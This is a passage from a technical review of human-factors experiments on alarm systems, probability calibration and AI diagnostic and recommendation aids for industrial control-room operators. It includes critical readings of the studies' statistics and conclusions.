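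The benefit does not appear in every experiment. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found that likelihood alarms led people to respond more to real alarms and less to false ones, particularly under high workload. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no advantage for a three-level alert over a two-level one in a cockpit traffic display, but their levels showed how close another aircraft was, not how likely a conflict was. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, made checking more demanding and still found no advantage over a plain alarm. That is harder to explain, since by the arithmetic a second level should become more valuable as checking becomes more demanding.

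Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) compared plain, three-stage and four-stage systems in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. The 44 students who took part could not check the system's output. The stages include the green light, so the four-stage system had three kinds of alert. The table shows the average number of containers students acted on.

| System | Alert | Share real | Alerts in 100 containers | Acted on |
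|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Alarm | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three stages | Alarm | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Warning | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four stages | Alarm | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber warning | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow warning | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with four stages and the most with the plain alarm. Yet with equal penalties, the fourth stage gave them no useful information, because acting on a 50 percent warning is no better than ignoring it. Someone who followed the best policy would make 17 errors with either likelihood system. The extra stage seems to have helped by making the right response more obvious. Students still acted on some of the 29 percent warnings but ignored almost all of the 18 percent ones.

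Both likelihood systems reduced needless repairs, but neither significantly reduced missed faults. That limits their value for safety, where missed faults matter most.

In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey also tested a simpler solution, a plain alarm with a stricter threshold. Of its signals, 69 percent were real. By design, the alarm itself missed more faults than any of the other systems. But people acted on all its signals, so people and alarm together missed the fewest faults. Of the 14 people using the four-stage system, 10 ignored most of the lowest warnings, in effect making it a stricter alarm.

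If the operator in the pump example could not check warnings, a plain alarm that went off only at the high level would do just as well, and the total cost would again be 27,900. But designers who can be blamed for an unannounced fault may refuse to build such an alarm. A low-level warning is also valuable to an operator who has time to check it.

### Relying too little on a better aid

People sometimes know that an aid is good and still don't use it enough. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students inspected products, represented by bars of varying length, and decided which to sort out. They worked first alone and then with an aid that recommended "Sort out" or "Pass". The aid was right 90 percent of the time for half of the students and 70 percent of the time for the other half. In each half, 20 students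 learned after every decision whether they had been right.

Wiczorek and Meyer scored performance as sensitivity, which is zero for someone who guesses and rises as people get better at telling faulty products from intact ones. The percentages below are approximate equivalents of these scores for someone who favours neither answer.

| | Sensitivity | Roughly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 1.8 | 82% |
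| Better aid alone | 2.6 | 90% |
| Student with better aid, no feedback | 2.0 | 84% |
| Student with better aid, feedback | 2.5 | 89% |
| Worse aid alone | 1.05 | 70% |
| Student with worse aid, with or without feedback | 1.6 | 79% |

Without feedback, students who had the better aid did not perform significantly better than students working alone, although they would have done best by simply following the aid. Students with the worse aid should have ignored it, but they followed it often enough to do worse than they had unaided. Feedback helped the first group, which had relied on the aid too little, but not the second, which had relied on it too much.

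The results only partly support the common explanation that people follow an aid when they trust it more than themselves. Students trusted the better aid about as much as their own judgment, although the aid was clearly more accurate. But their confidence in themselves did not predict how they used the aid, and their trust predicted only how readily they passed products the aid had approved. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, following some of its advice and adding some of their own judgment, however good the aid is. They suggest telling users how certain each recommendation is, so that users can follow the certain ones and use their own judgment for the rest.

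Feedback on whether a prediction was right is easy to give in a simulated inspection but harder in a plant. If an operator acts on a forecast that the pulp's Kappa number will reach 34 and it stays at 30, the forecast may have been wrong or the action may have worked. A mill can check only the forecasts that operators didn't act on, and these may not be typical. On an inspection line, however, a supervisor can measure a sample of the rejected parts.

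### Stated percentages and calibration

The calculations so far assume that the stated probability is correct. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that 80 percent of the alarms labelled 80 percent are real. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. For example, it might rain on only 70 percent of the days forecast to have a 90 percent chance of rain. In the pump example, if the display gave the low-level alarm a 40 percent chance of being real when the true figure was 15 percent, the operator would clean the pump after each alarm, spending 200 to avoid an average loss of 150.

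Calibration can also lapse when the plant changes. If better maintenance reduced blockages from 5 percent of intervals to 1 percent, the share of high-level alarms that are real would fall from 76 to 38 percent with the same alarm. A label that still showed 76 percent would then be double the true figure. A calibrated figure is also not necessarily useful. If blockages occurred in 5 percent of intervals, software that gave every interval a 5 percent chance of a blockage would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the operator decide when to clean the pump.

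Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibrating a model's probabilities changes people's decisions. They corrected a rain-forecasting network so that the average gap between its stated and actual probabilities shrank from about 9 percentage points to less than 1. Online participants saw 20 forecasts each and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. A second test used loan applications. Correcting the network alone did not bring decisions significantly closer to the forecasts or change people's ratings of trust.

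The researchers attribute this to people's known tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. With the formula and setting that Nizri and colleagues used, people treat a stated 90 percent like 79 percent and 15 percent like 21 percent. An operator with this tendency would judge the low-level pump alarm to be just above the 20 percent threshold and clean the pump when it was not worth it.

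Their remedy is to alter the displayed number in advance so that it has the intended effect. This brought decisions closer to the forecasts, but that doesn't prove that people chose well, because the participants had no costs against which to judge a choice. The remedy would also be risky in a control room. The low-level alarm's 15 percent would appear as about 8 percent, which would mislead any operator or engineer who used the figure in a calculation. Stating the threshold beside the true probability would avoid this problem.

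People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated system if its errors are consistent. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour of dots on a screen. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue. One group had an overconfident AI, which was right only about half the time when it stated 75 percent confidence. That group's correct judgments rose from 55 percent in the first ten of 50 trials to 87 percent in the last ten. People with a well-calibrated AI ended at 86 percent, and those with an underconfident one at 88 percent.

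A fourth group had an AI that was more often right when it stated low confidence. This group reached only 69 percent, and 44 percent of its members never learned to use the stated confidence properly. Operators might therefore learn to read "90" as "70", but they would struggle if a faulty sensor made the software most confident when it was wrong. These participants also learned the correct answer seconds after each judgment. An operator who sees a few real faults a year would need far longer to learn how to read the software's confidence, and its calibration could change during that time.

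People can misunderstand what a figure refers to even when the figure is correct. Operators at the mine and the mill, for example, mistook intervals of past forecast error for the limits of the process.

### How far students stand in for operators

Wiczorek and Meyer acknowledge that operators have far more training and experience with their equipment than students, but expect the basic mechanisms to be similar in both groups. This seems reasonable for some findings. The arithmetic of false alarms is the same for both, and the operator at Södra Cell who checked trend lines and cleared most alarms was doing roughly what the students did when they could check. But the exact response rates and the best number of levels could easily differ.

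The largest difference between these experiments and control rooms is how often faults occur. In most of the experiments, 30 percent or more of the containers were bad, because otherwise a session would have contained too few faults to measure. Control-room operators see real faults much less often, so a much larger share of their alarms is likely to be false, and they have fewer chances to learn how reliable each level is. The students' checks were also always correct, whereas an operator may be checking against a badly calibrated sensor. The students lost two points for missing a fault, and a fault missed by an operator could lead to hours of lost production or an injury.

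A study with professionals is not automatically better evidence. In *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* (Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues, 2022), ten construction experts saw a dashboard with optimistic, moderate and pessimistic cost scenarios for renovating a seven-storey building. They were asked to predict costs with and without indicators of how reliable the underlying data were. Six declined to make a prediction without the indicators, and two declined with them. Four adjusted their choice of scenario to the indicated reliability.

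The indicators made the experts more willing to decide, but the researchers did not score the predictions against actual costs, so they could not tell whether the experts decided better. Average confidence rose from 1.6 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. It also rose, from 1.8 to 2.2, when the indicators marked the data as unreliable and confidence should have stayed low. With only ten people, this rise could be due to chance, but it is a reason to test displays with unreliable data before operators use them.

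The student tasks are more like an inspector's work on a discrete line than a digester operator's. The students passed or reworked a container every few seconds, whereas a digester operator considers one Kappa forecast for hours and has several possible adjustments. The students also needed only to decide whether an alarm was real, because the same button repaired every fault. They never had to choose between competing diagnoses, unlike operators in simulators, who see a percentage beside each possible cause.

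## Simulator experiments on early warnings and root-cause diagnoses

In a plant simulator, participants usually know that something is wrong and have to find the cause while a single fault disturbs one piece of equipment after another.

### Why one fault raises many alarms

Most alarms compare one reading with a fixed limit, regardless of conditions elsewhere in the plant. Ung's (2025) doctoral thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*, gives the example of a blocked valve. Pressure rises on one side of the blockage, while pressure and flow fall on the other. A temperature may also fall if the blockage affects heat transfer. The operator receives three or four alarms for these changes but none for the valve itself.

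Plants also have more alarms than they used to. Each alarm on an old panel needed its own light and sensor connection, but on a computer an engineer only has to set a limit, so engineers have kept adding alarms as they discovered new faults.

Under a common industry definition, an alarm flood begins when one operator receives ten or more alarms within ten minutes. Floods can be far worse. Two operators received 275 alarms in the 10.7 minutes before the July 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, according to Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*. Even if the operators had shared the alarms equally, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm.

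To study how people diagnose such faults, Adhitya and colleagues simulated a depropanizer, a distillation column that separates propane and similar light hydrocarbons from butane and heavier ones. Hot oil boils the liquid at the bottom. Cooling water condenses the vapour from the top, and a pump returns part of the liquid, called reflux, to cool the column. In one scenario this pump gradually fails. The table lists when each resulting alarm occurred and when prediction software announced it, in seconds from the start of the scenario.

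| Alarm | Warning | Alarm sounds | Physical reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tray temperature high | 10 | 24 | Less cool liquid returns to the column |
| Reflux drum level high | 72 | 80 | The weak pump leaves liquid in the drum |
| Reflux temperature high | 74 | 88 | Cooling is reduced |
| Tray 26 temperature high | 98 | 143 | The loss of cooling spreads through the column |
| Bottom liquid level low | 106 | 145 | Less vapour condenses |
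| Tray 34 temperature high | 139 | 176 | The loss of cooling spreads further |
| Bottom product temperature high | 229 | 249 | The loss of cooling reaches the bottom |
| Column pressure high | 239 | 253 | Vapour builds up |

None of the eight alarms refers to the pump, so the operator has to infer the fault from the pattern. A hot top tray alone could also mean that the cooling water has failed, but then the drum would run low, whereas a weak pump lets it fill up.

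Some faults cannot be told apart in this way. A loss of hot oil and a fouled reboiler (the heat exchanger at the bottom) raise the same three alarms in the same order. Only the hot-oil flow reading, which has no alarm, distinguishes them. A loss of cooling water and a fouled condenser also raise identical alarms, and the column has no sensor to distinguish them. Adhitya and colleagues accepted either answer for that pair.

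### Warnings before the alarms

An operator who knows which alarms are coming can start looking for the cause sooner. Adhitya and colleagues tested this idea with a system called Early Warning, which adds a panel of predicted alarms and their expected times to the ordinary alarm display.

The participants were 61 chemical engineering students, nearly all in their third or fourth year. They watched the column on two screens, could open a trend for any of its 23 measured variables, and chose a diagnosis from a list of nine options when they felt ready. Each student diagnosed three faults with the predictions and three without. The first fault in each set was practice, although the students did not know this, so each condition had 122 scored diagnoses. A correct diagnosis earned 1 point, and a wrong one earned half a point if it placed the fault in the correct part of the column.

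The warnings came an average of 28 seconds before the alarms. Students who had them submitted a diagnosis after an average of 124 seconds, compared with 144 seconds for students without them. Their diagnoses were not more accurate. The average score was 0.65 with warnings and 0.70 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published spread of the scores suggests that the true effect is between a loss of 0.16 and a gain of 0.05. The warnings therefore probably do not improve accuracy much, and a moderate loss is still possible.

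Adhitya and colleagues attribute the result to the warnings containing the same information as the alarms, only earlier. A student who would blame the condenser after seeing the alarms would also blame it after seeing the warnings. Early Warning forecasts symptoms but does not diagnose their root cause.

The students differed in how they used the extra time. Adhitya and colleagues compared the 21 students with the highest total scores and the 20 with the lowest. The high scorers averaged 0.94 both with and without warnings, but this is weak evidence about the warnings because a student needed at least 3.5 of 4 points to enter the group. The low scorers averaged 0.46 without warnings and 0.29 with them. With warnings, they also made fewer clicks on the display, 3.8 per task instead of 5.8, and directed more of them at the variables in alarm. They may have settled on a cause before they had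 seen enough of the pattern. Adhitya and colleagues did not report a significance test for the drop in scores, so it is only suggestive.

More than three quarters of the students rated the predictions as helpful, so high ratings again accompanied decisions that were no more accurate. The ratings may reflect the time saved, which would matter in a fast-moving fault. The test also favoured the software because, in the scored scenarios, it correctly predicted all 19 alarms and gave no false warnings, which no plant could count on.

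The students could not act on their diagnoses, so the experiment does not show whether diagnosing the fault 20 seconds earlier would have shortened the disturbance. Adhitya and colleagues suggest a better test in which participants correct the fault and researchers measure how long the plant stays abnormal. In that test, a fast but wrong diagnosis would count against the warnings.

Another approach is to show operators fewer alarms. Ung summarises two simulator studies with working operators. On an ethylene plant simulator, eleven qualified operators lost less material and reported a lower workload when they had better alarm handling and more automation. Eight nuclear operators had better situation awareness when software reduced the number of alarms. The results are encouraging, but reducing the alarms does not by itself identify the fault that caused the remaining ones.

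### A diagnosis during the flood

Ung tested a tool that does name the cause. The PER4Mance simulator adds an operator's interface to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers also use to test fault explanations. One screen shows production figures, a diagram of the plant, the alarm table and the diagnosis panel, and the other shows trends and the valve controls.

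Only two of the plant's built-in faults produced an alarm flood, so Ung used both.

| Fault | Alarms | What the alarms reveal | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of feed A | 27 in about 15 minutes | The first alarm reports low flow of feed A | Recognise that no A is arriving and pause the plant |
| Change in the ratio of A to C | 15 in about 8 minutes | Only the consequences | Open the valve for A by hand to increase its flow |

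Students rated the 15-alarm fault as more work than the 27-alarm one. The difficulty of an alarm flood apparently depended less on the number of alarms than on whether any of them pointed to the cause. The alarm rates in both floods were far below the rate at Milford Haven.

A researcher triggered prepared diagnoses while the students believed that the software was working by itself, a technique called the Wizard of Oz method. The panel showed its first message after three alarms and updated it after six, nine and twelve. It listed either two or three possible faults with percentages that added up to 100, or a single fault with 90 percent. A button beside each fault highlighted the related alarms in the table. The students had to work out how to respond without advice from the tool.

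Twenty chemical engineering students each handled one fault with the tool and the other without it. Two days earlier, they received a training video that covered both faults. To measure situation awareness, Ung paused the simulator three times, blanked the screens and asked six questions about the state of the plant, what it meant and what would happen next. The pauses came during normal running, during the flood and after the student took corrective action.

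Students scored higher on situation awareness overall when they had the tool, but scores were above 80 percent in every condition, so the tool had little room to improve them. Ung found no significant difference in the answers students gave during the flood, when an operator most needs to understand the plant.

Two more specific findings are weaker than Ung presents them. Ung reports that the tool helped students predict what the plant would do next, especially in the harder fault. For the two faults together, the printed test statistic of 4.00 with 20 participants gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 limit. Ung also reports that the tool improved awareness after the corrective action in the harder fault, but the results section gives 73 percent with the tool and 88 percent without it. Either the two figures are swapped, or the tool made awareness worse at that point.

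The type of fault affected the students' NASA-TLX workload ratings, but the tool had no significant effect on them. The results therefore do not support Ung's statement in the abstract that the tool also reduced cognitive workload.

Eye-tracking showed a clearer change in behaviour. With the tool, students spent a smaller share of their time looking at the alarm table and a larger share on the production figures. They also looked more often at the diagnosis panel, as expected, since it displayed only "Fault found: Unknown" without the tool. These findings come from 25 usable recordings out of 40. Ung considers the shift beneficial because the alarm table can overwhelm an operator, but the table is also where a student would find evidence against a wrong diagnosis.

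Ung does not report the most important measure, which is whether students chose the right action more often with the tool. The students had to diagnose and correct the fault, but Ung reports only their awareness, workload and gaze.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

In a further experiment, Ung recorded the actions of another 20 chemical engineering students as they faced the same two faults, this time always with the tool. It diagnosed one fault correctly and the other incorrectly. The alarms and readings were the same in both cases, so a student could have detected the error by analysing them. Ung had warned the students that the AI could make mistakes.

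| | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to act, change in ratio of A to C | 64 seconds | 141 seconds |
| Average time to act, loss of feed A | 68 seconds | 174 seconds |
| Right corrective action, both faults together | 11 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average workload rating, out of 100 | 64 | 68 |

Ung reports an odds ratio of 6.93 and states that 85 percent of students followed the wrong diagnosis, but does not give the counts of right actions in the text. The only counts that fit both figures are 11 of 20 with a correct diagnosis and 3 of 20 with a wrong one. The odds of a right action were therefore about seven times higher with a correct diagnosis (11 to 9 against 3 to 17), while the probability was less than four times higher (55 percent against 15 percent).

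The exact significance levels for response time are unreliable. For each fault, Ung compared ten students who received a correct diagnosis with ten others who received a wrong one, but reports a paired test, which requires two measurements from the same people. The effect is probably real, because the groups switched roles between the faults. The ten students who were fast on one fault, with a correct diagnosis, were slow on the other, with a wrong one, and a difference in ability between the groups could not produce that pattern.

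Wrong diagnoses also lowered situation awareness at all three levels, from reading the plant's present state to predicting its future. As expected, awareness was the same in both conditions before the fault began, but it was lower with wrong diagnoses during the flood and after the corrective action. The students also trusted the tool less and said they were less willing to rely on it, although the result for willingness is borderline.

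Yet most of them still chose a wrong action. Ung concludes that people can lose trust in an aid and still follow it, especially under a high workload. The longer response times fit this account. Students who hesitated for more than two minutes had perhaps noticed a mismatch but found no better explanation. An operator in that position may well prefer a doubtful diagnosis to none at all.

The 85 percent figure probably overstates how many students followed the tool. Ung graded only whether the corrective action was right, so a student who rejected the wrong diagnosis and then made a different mistake would count as having followed it. Such mistakes were common, as nine of the 20 students chose a wrong action even when the diagnosis was correct. The wrong diagnoses thus added about 40 percentage points to a 45 percent failure rate.

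Many participants failed even with the right cause in front of them, perhaps because both faults leave the plant short of A but need very different responses. Opening the valve helps when the ratio has changed but does nothing when no A is arriving, so an operator who reads "low feed A" still has to know which fault has occurred. This supports aids that name the corrective action, though an error in such an aid leads directly to a wrong adjustment.

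Because every student in this experiment had the tool, its results cannot show whether the tool does more good than harm. That depends on how often the diagnosis is correct and on how well people manage alone. If q is the share of correct diagnoses, Ung's figures suggest that students with the tool would choose the right action in this share of cases:

0.55q + 0.15(1 − q) = 0.15 + 0.40q

Ung cites an algorithm that matched new alarm floods to past ones with an average accuracy of 92 percent in a case study of an offshore oil and gas plant. At that accuracy (q = 0.92), students would act correctly about 52 percent of the time. The tool would help if they acted correctly less often than that without it, and do harm if they did so more often. The earlier experiment could have measured how often students act correctly without the tool, but that figure is missing.

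This calculation assumes that students would treat a reliable tool as they treated this one, which was new to them and wrong half the time. After months of correct diagnoses, operators might check less and follow the remaining errors even more often. Those errors would also come at bad moments, when a fault is new and the algorithm has no similar past flood to match. But experienced operators know their plant and might catch errors that the students missed. Ung acknowledges that novices lack the expertise to evaluate the AI's output critically.

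### Percentages and highlighted alarms

The tool explained its diagnosis by showing likelihoods as percentages and highlighting related alarms. Neither experiment tested the tool without these explanations, so their separate effects are unknown. They could have made a wrong diagnosis easier to reject, or more convincing.

The design suggests that the percentages and highlighted alarms could not have helped students much in detecting errors. Ung describes the same rule for the percentages whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, so a wrong diagnosis shown alone would also have carried 90 percent, and students could not have used the number to spot it. The highlighted alarms were also the same in both conditions, so a student who pressed the button to check a wrong diagnosis would have seen genuine alarms that appeared to support it.

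A real tool might have the same weakness, because most alarms in a flood are consequences that several faults share. In the depropanizer, highlighting a hot top tray and high column pressure would support a diagnosis of lost cooling water or a failing pump equally well. The level in the reflux drum is the useful evidence because it differs between the two faults. A display could show such a distinguishing reading for each candidate fault, or list the alarms that a diagnosis doesn't explain. Researchers could test this display against a diagnosis alone, adding percentages and highlighting separately, and include both right and wrong diagnoses in every version.

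### Showing what the automation is doing

During a fault, an operator also needs to explain the behaviour of the plant's automation. Ung recounts a simulator study by Skjerve and colleagues in which a small leak developed in a system that regulates the pressure of a nuclear reactor. The automatic controller compensated, and the pressure stayed normal. When a second leak began, the automation started extra pumps, which hid that leak too. The controllers worked as designed, but they removed the symptoms that would have alerted the crew to the leaks.

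One remedy is to make the controllers' actions visible. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on this idea with licensed operating crews in full-scale nuclear plant simulators. In two of them, crews performed better when displays showed the workings of automation attached to individual components, such as controllers, protection systems and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold.

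In the remaining experiment, automation carried out the steps of operating procedures by itself. Skraaning and Jamieson represented it in separate displays for the automated agent, and the benefits did not reappear. They advise caution in extending the principle from component-level automation to software agents.

Both the type of automation and the type of display changed, so it is unclear why the results differed. A component display shows something the operator already wants to know, such as why a valve will not open, and the operator can check this against the valve's behaviour. A separate display about an agent gives the operator something else to monitor. If that is the reason, marking a root-cause tool's evidence on the plant diagram would work better than putting its explanation in a separate panel, but nobody has tested this with Ung's tool.

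Making automation visible can also overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, mention a 2009 simulator experiment that demonstrated this. They contrast two systems from outside the process industry that work unseen. Boeing designed a flight-control function of the 737 MAX this way, and when a faulty sensor triggered it, pilots had to fight a system they did not know about. Drivers, however, have little reason to want a display of their car's electronic stability control. The difference is whether a person has to step in when the automation goes wrong, and a plant operator usually does.

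Skraaning and colleagues also reviewed experiments on a leading model of transparency, developed for military software agents, in which each level of disclosure adds information to the one before. More disclosure improved performance and trust in some experiments but not in others. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and any effects on situation awareness were small. Researchers had implemented the levels differently from one display to the next, and Skraaning and colleagues wanted comparisons with a baseline. They judge the evidence too inconsistent to validate the model.

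For opaque software, they propose a compromise in which operators receive a simplified rationale that lets them justify and trust the software's decisions. Ung's highlighted alarms were a rationale of this sort, but they were the same for right and wrong diagnoses, so they could justify either and could not help operators judge when to withhold trust.

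## Simulator experiments on recommended actions

In Ung's experiment with right and wrong diagnoses, nine of 20 students chose a wrong action even after a correct diagnosis. Some decision aids therefore also tell the operator which setting to change. Researchers at Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and the Danish software company Hugin Expert built such an aid for a simulated formaldehyde plant and tested it on people.

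### From sensor readings to a recommended setting

The plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. A pump draws liquid methanol from a storage tank, and nitrogen flows in to fill the space. If the nitrogen stops, the pressure falls, and the tank may collapse or draw in air, which can form a flammable mixture.

The aid's main component is an influence diagram. It starts from a network of variables, such as nitrogen flow and tank pressure, with tables giving the probability of each value for every combination of the variables that affect it. It then adds the actions open to the operator and the cost of each possible outcome. Mietkiewicz and colleagues based most of these tables on physical equations. Pressure, for example, follows from the gas law:

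pressure = (gas mass × 8,314 × 298) / (28 × gas volume)

Pressure is in pascals, mass in kilograms and volume in cubic metres. The temperature is 298 kelvin, and 28 is the molar mass of nitrogen. If the tank holds 11.5 kilograms of nitrogen in the 10 cubic metres above the liquid, the pressure is about 101,800 pascals, within the model's safe range of 101,200 to 102,600. Nitrogen normally flows in at about 4 cubic metres an hour. If that flow stops while the pump removes methanol at the same rate, the space above the liquid grows by half a cubic metre in seven and a half minutes and the pressure falls to about 96,900 pascals. In the model, an accident is certain below 96,800 pascals.

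Software trained on a mill's records can link extra alkali with higher Kappa. A model built from equations avoids this problem because its equations specify how nitrogen affects pressure, regardless of how operators have behaved in the past. But someone has to write the equations for each part of the plant. For one of the three test faults, the developers found it infeasible to model the whole process, so they modelled only the parts that the fault required.

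In the first test fault, the automatic pressure controller fails and the nitrogen flow drops. The aid detects this by measuring how badly the readings fit together:

conflict = log [ P(reading 1) × P(reading 2) × … / P(all readings together) ]

A positive result means that the readings occur together less often than they would by chance. Suppose the controller is in automatic mode 90 percent of the time and the flow is low 4 percent of the time, but both are true only 1 percent of the time. The ratio is (0.9 × 0.04) / 0.01 = 3.6, so the conflict is positive. The aid then adds a possible fault to the calculation. If a control failure has a probability of 1 percent and occurs together with both readings 0.9 percent of the time, the ratio drops to (0.9 × 0.04 × 0.01) / 0.009 = 0.04. Its logarithm is negative, so the fault explains the readings, and the aid reports a control failure.

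Next, the aid compares the possible actions by their expected cost. For each action, it forecasts the plant's state minute by minute for ten minutes, multiplies the probability of each outcome by its cost and adds up the results. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest a cost of about $1 million for a tank explosion. If staying in automatic mode carried a 60 percent chance of an accident that expensive, its expected cost would be $600,000. A moderate manual flow that reduced the chance to 1 percent would lower the expected cost to $10,000. In the actual test, the best action was to switch off automatic control and set the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour.

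The diagram gives a range because exact values would make its tables too large. A second program narrows the range using reinforcement learning. It learns by trial and error in the simulated plant, with a penalty that grows as the process moves away from its targets. The developers trained separate programs for different faults. The one for tank pressure proposed 5.6 cubic metres an hour, which the aid displayed because it was within the diagram's range of 4 to 7. If the program had proposed 9, the aid would have shown only the range.

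The operator then sees the suspected cause and a short list of steps, including the setting of 5.6, and carries them out by hand. A button for acknowledging the advice blinks whenever the advice changes.

The range check catches an extreme number but not a wrong diagnosis. In the second test fault, the main nitrogen supply fails, and the aid first diagnoses a control failure, as before. After ten seconds the flow is still too low despite the new setting, so the aid changes its diagnosis to a supply failure. It then recommends switching to the backup supply, which takes two minutes to start, and slowing the pump in the meantime. In the third fault, a temperature controller fails and the manual control does not work either. The aid tells the operator to call the supervisor and then recommends cooling-water temperatures to stop the reactor overheating.

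Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, propose adding a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state, here whether the operator is heading for failure, from a sequence of observations such as readings, alarms and clicks. They report 95.8 percent accuracy in predicting who would fail the third scenario. However, they fitted the model after the experiment and identified the failure state by checking which participants had failed. No participant received advice based on the model, so the experiment did not test whether such advice helps.

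### One experiment in several papers

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the full experiment. The 92 volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering at Politecnico di Torino, were split into four equal groups. After up to 45 minutes of training, they all faced the three faults in the same order, for 15 to 18 minutes each. The plant had 80 alarms, including irrelevant ones.

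| Group | Alarms | Written procedures | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Only the comparison between groups 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the aid. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report it for 48 people, Abbas and colleagues for 47, and Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, for 41. The plant, faults and displays are the same in all three papers, and the last two cite the same dataset, *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024). The samples almost certainly overlap and come from one experiment, so the papers' agreement does not count as replication.

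### Faster responses, similar outcomes

The table shows average times in seconds for 21 people in each group.

| Fault | First control action, without aid | First control action, with aid | Corrective adjustment, without aid | Corrective adjustment, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature controller fails | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

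The differences are statistically significant for both measures in the second fault, only for the first action in the first fault, and for neither measure in the third. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also rated overall performance as optimal, good or poor, and the group with the aid did better on the first two faults. But this rating depends on how quickly people cleared the low-pressure alarm compared with other participants, so it is another measure of speed.

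Abbas and colleagues found that the consequences, which ranged from a safe state to a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups, even though speed mattered in this plant. In the hypothetical tank above, the operator has about seven and a half minutes before an accident, and making an adjustment 206 seconds earlier saves almost half of that time. Either the slower group usually had enough time, or the faster group lost its advantage later.

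The experiment also can't show how much of the saved time came from the advice. The aid could report a fault before the first alarm, and it also named the cause, shortened the procedure and supplied an exact number. An early warning alone might have produced part of the gain, as it did for the students who diagnosed faults in the distillation column.

In the third fault, the best cooling temperature kept rising and falling, so participants had to change the setting repeatedly while alarms piled up. Participants with the aid followed the prescribed actions less accurately in this fault and reported a higher workload. When people cannot keep up with the recommendations, Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the software make the adjustments or leaving the fault to the operator.

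### Workload and situation awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) conclude that the aid reduced workload, but their questionnaire results hardly support this. The groups did not differ significantly in overall NASA-TLX score or in any individual rating, including mental demand, time pressure and effort, except frustration, which was lower with the aid. One significant difference in seven comparisons could easily be due to chance.

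The physical measurements are also mixed. Pulse was lower with the aid, but not significantly so after the researchers adjusted for each person's resting level, and skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Pupils, which widen with mental effort, were clearly smaller with the aid, at about 3.3 millimetres instead of 3.6. This is the best evidence for a lower workload, but pupils also respond to brightness, and the two groups looked at different parts of the screen. The researchers also analysed each person's three scenarios as if they came from three people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

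Results for situation awareness also conflict. On a questionnaire filled in after each fault, the groups did not differ significantly on any of ten items. But when researchers asked questions during the fault and scored the answers, the group with the aid did significantly worse overall. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who work through a procedure take longer but understand the situation better. Abbas and colleagues found the same drop, although their abstract states that situation awareness increased.

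The drop may partly reflect differences in what people were asked and when. Researchers asked people without the aid which alarm they would check first, and why. They asked people with the aid, "What is the AI decision support system about?" For the second question, they asked people without the aid why an alarm had gone off, and people with it what the suggestion was and whether it was clear. People with the aid also often had to answer earlier, in some cases in the second minute instead of the sixth.

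The wording of the questions also complicates a more encouraging result. Among people with the aid, those who acknowledged its advice more often had better situation awareness. But anyone who has read the advice will do better on a question about it. A fair comparison would ask both groups about the plant, for example whether the tank pressure was rising.

### Advice beside a written procedure

Many participants in the fourth group did not use the advice much. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that many preferred the familiar on-screen procedures, and that some turned to the advice only when they saw they were running out of time. Several did not notice it at first. Others skipped crucial steps and failed to solve the problem.

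Participants also had trouble when they tried to follow both the procedure and the advice. The procedure covered troubleshooting, action and checking, while the advice listed only the necessary actions. Some participants took the differences for contradictions and stopped using the advice. People also abandoned recommended actions because they could not tell whether these were working. That is a reasonable worry in a plant that reacts slowly, and neither the advice nor the procedure always included how long to wait.

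One participant relied on the procedures and failed to control a fault, yet reported more trust in the aid than a participant who had followed its advice. Abbas and colleagues interpret this as regret at not having taken the advice. A trust questionnaire would have been a poor way to tell who was relying on the aid.

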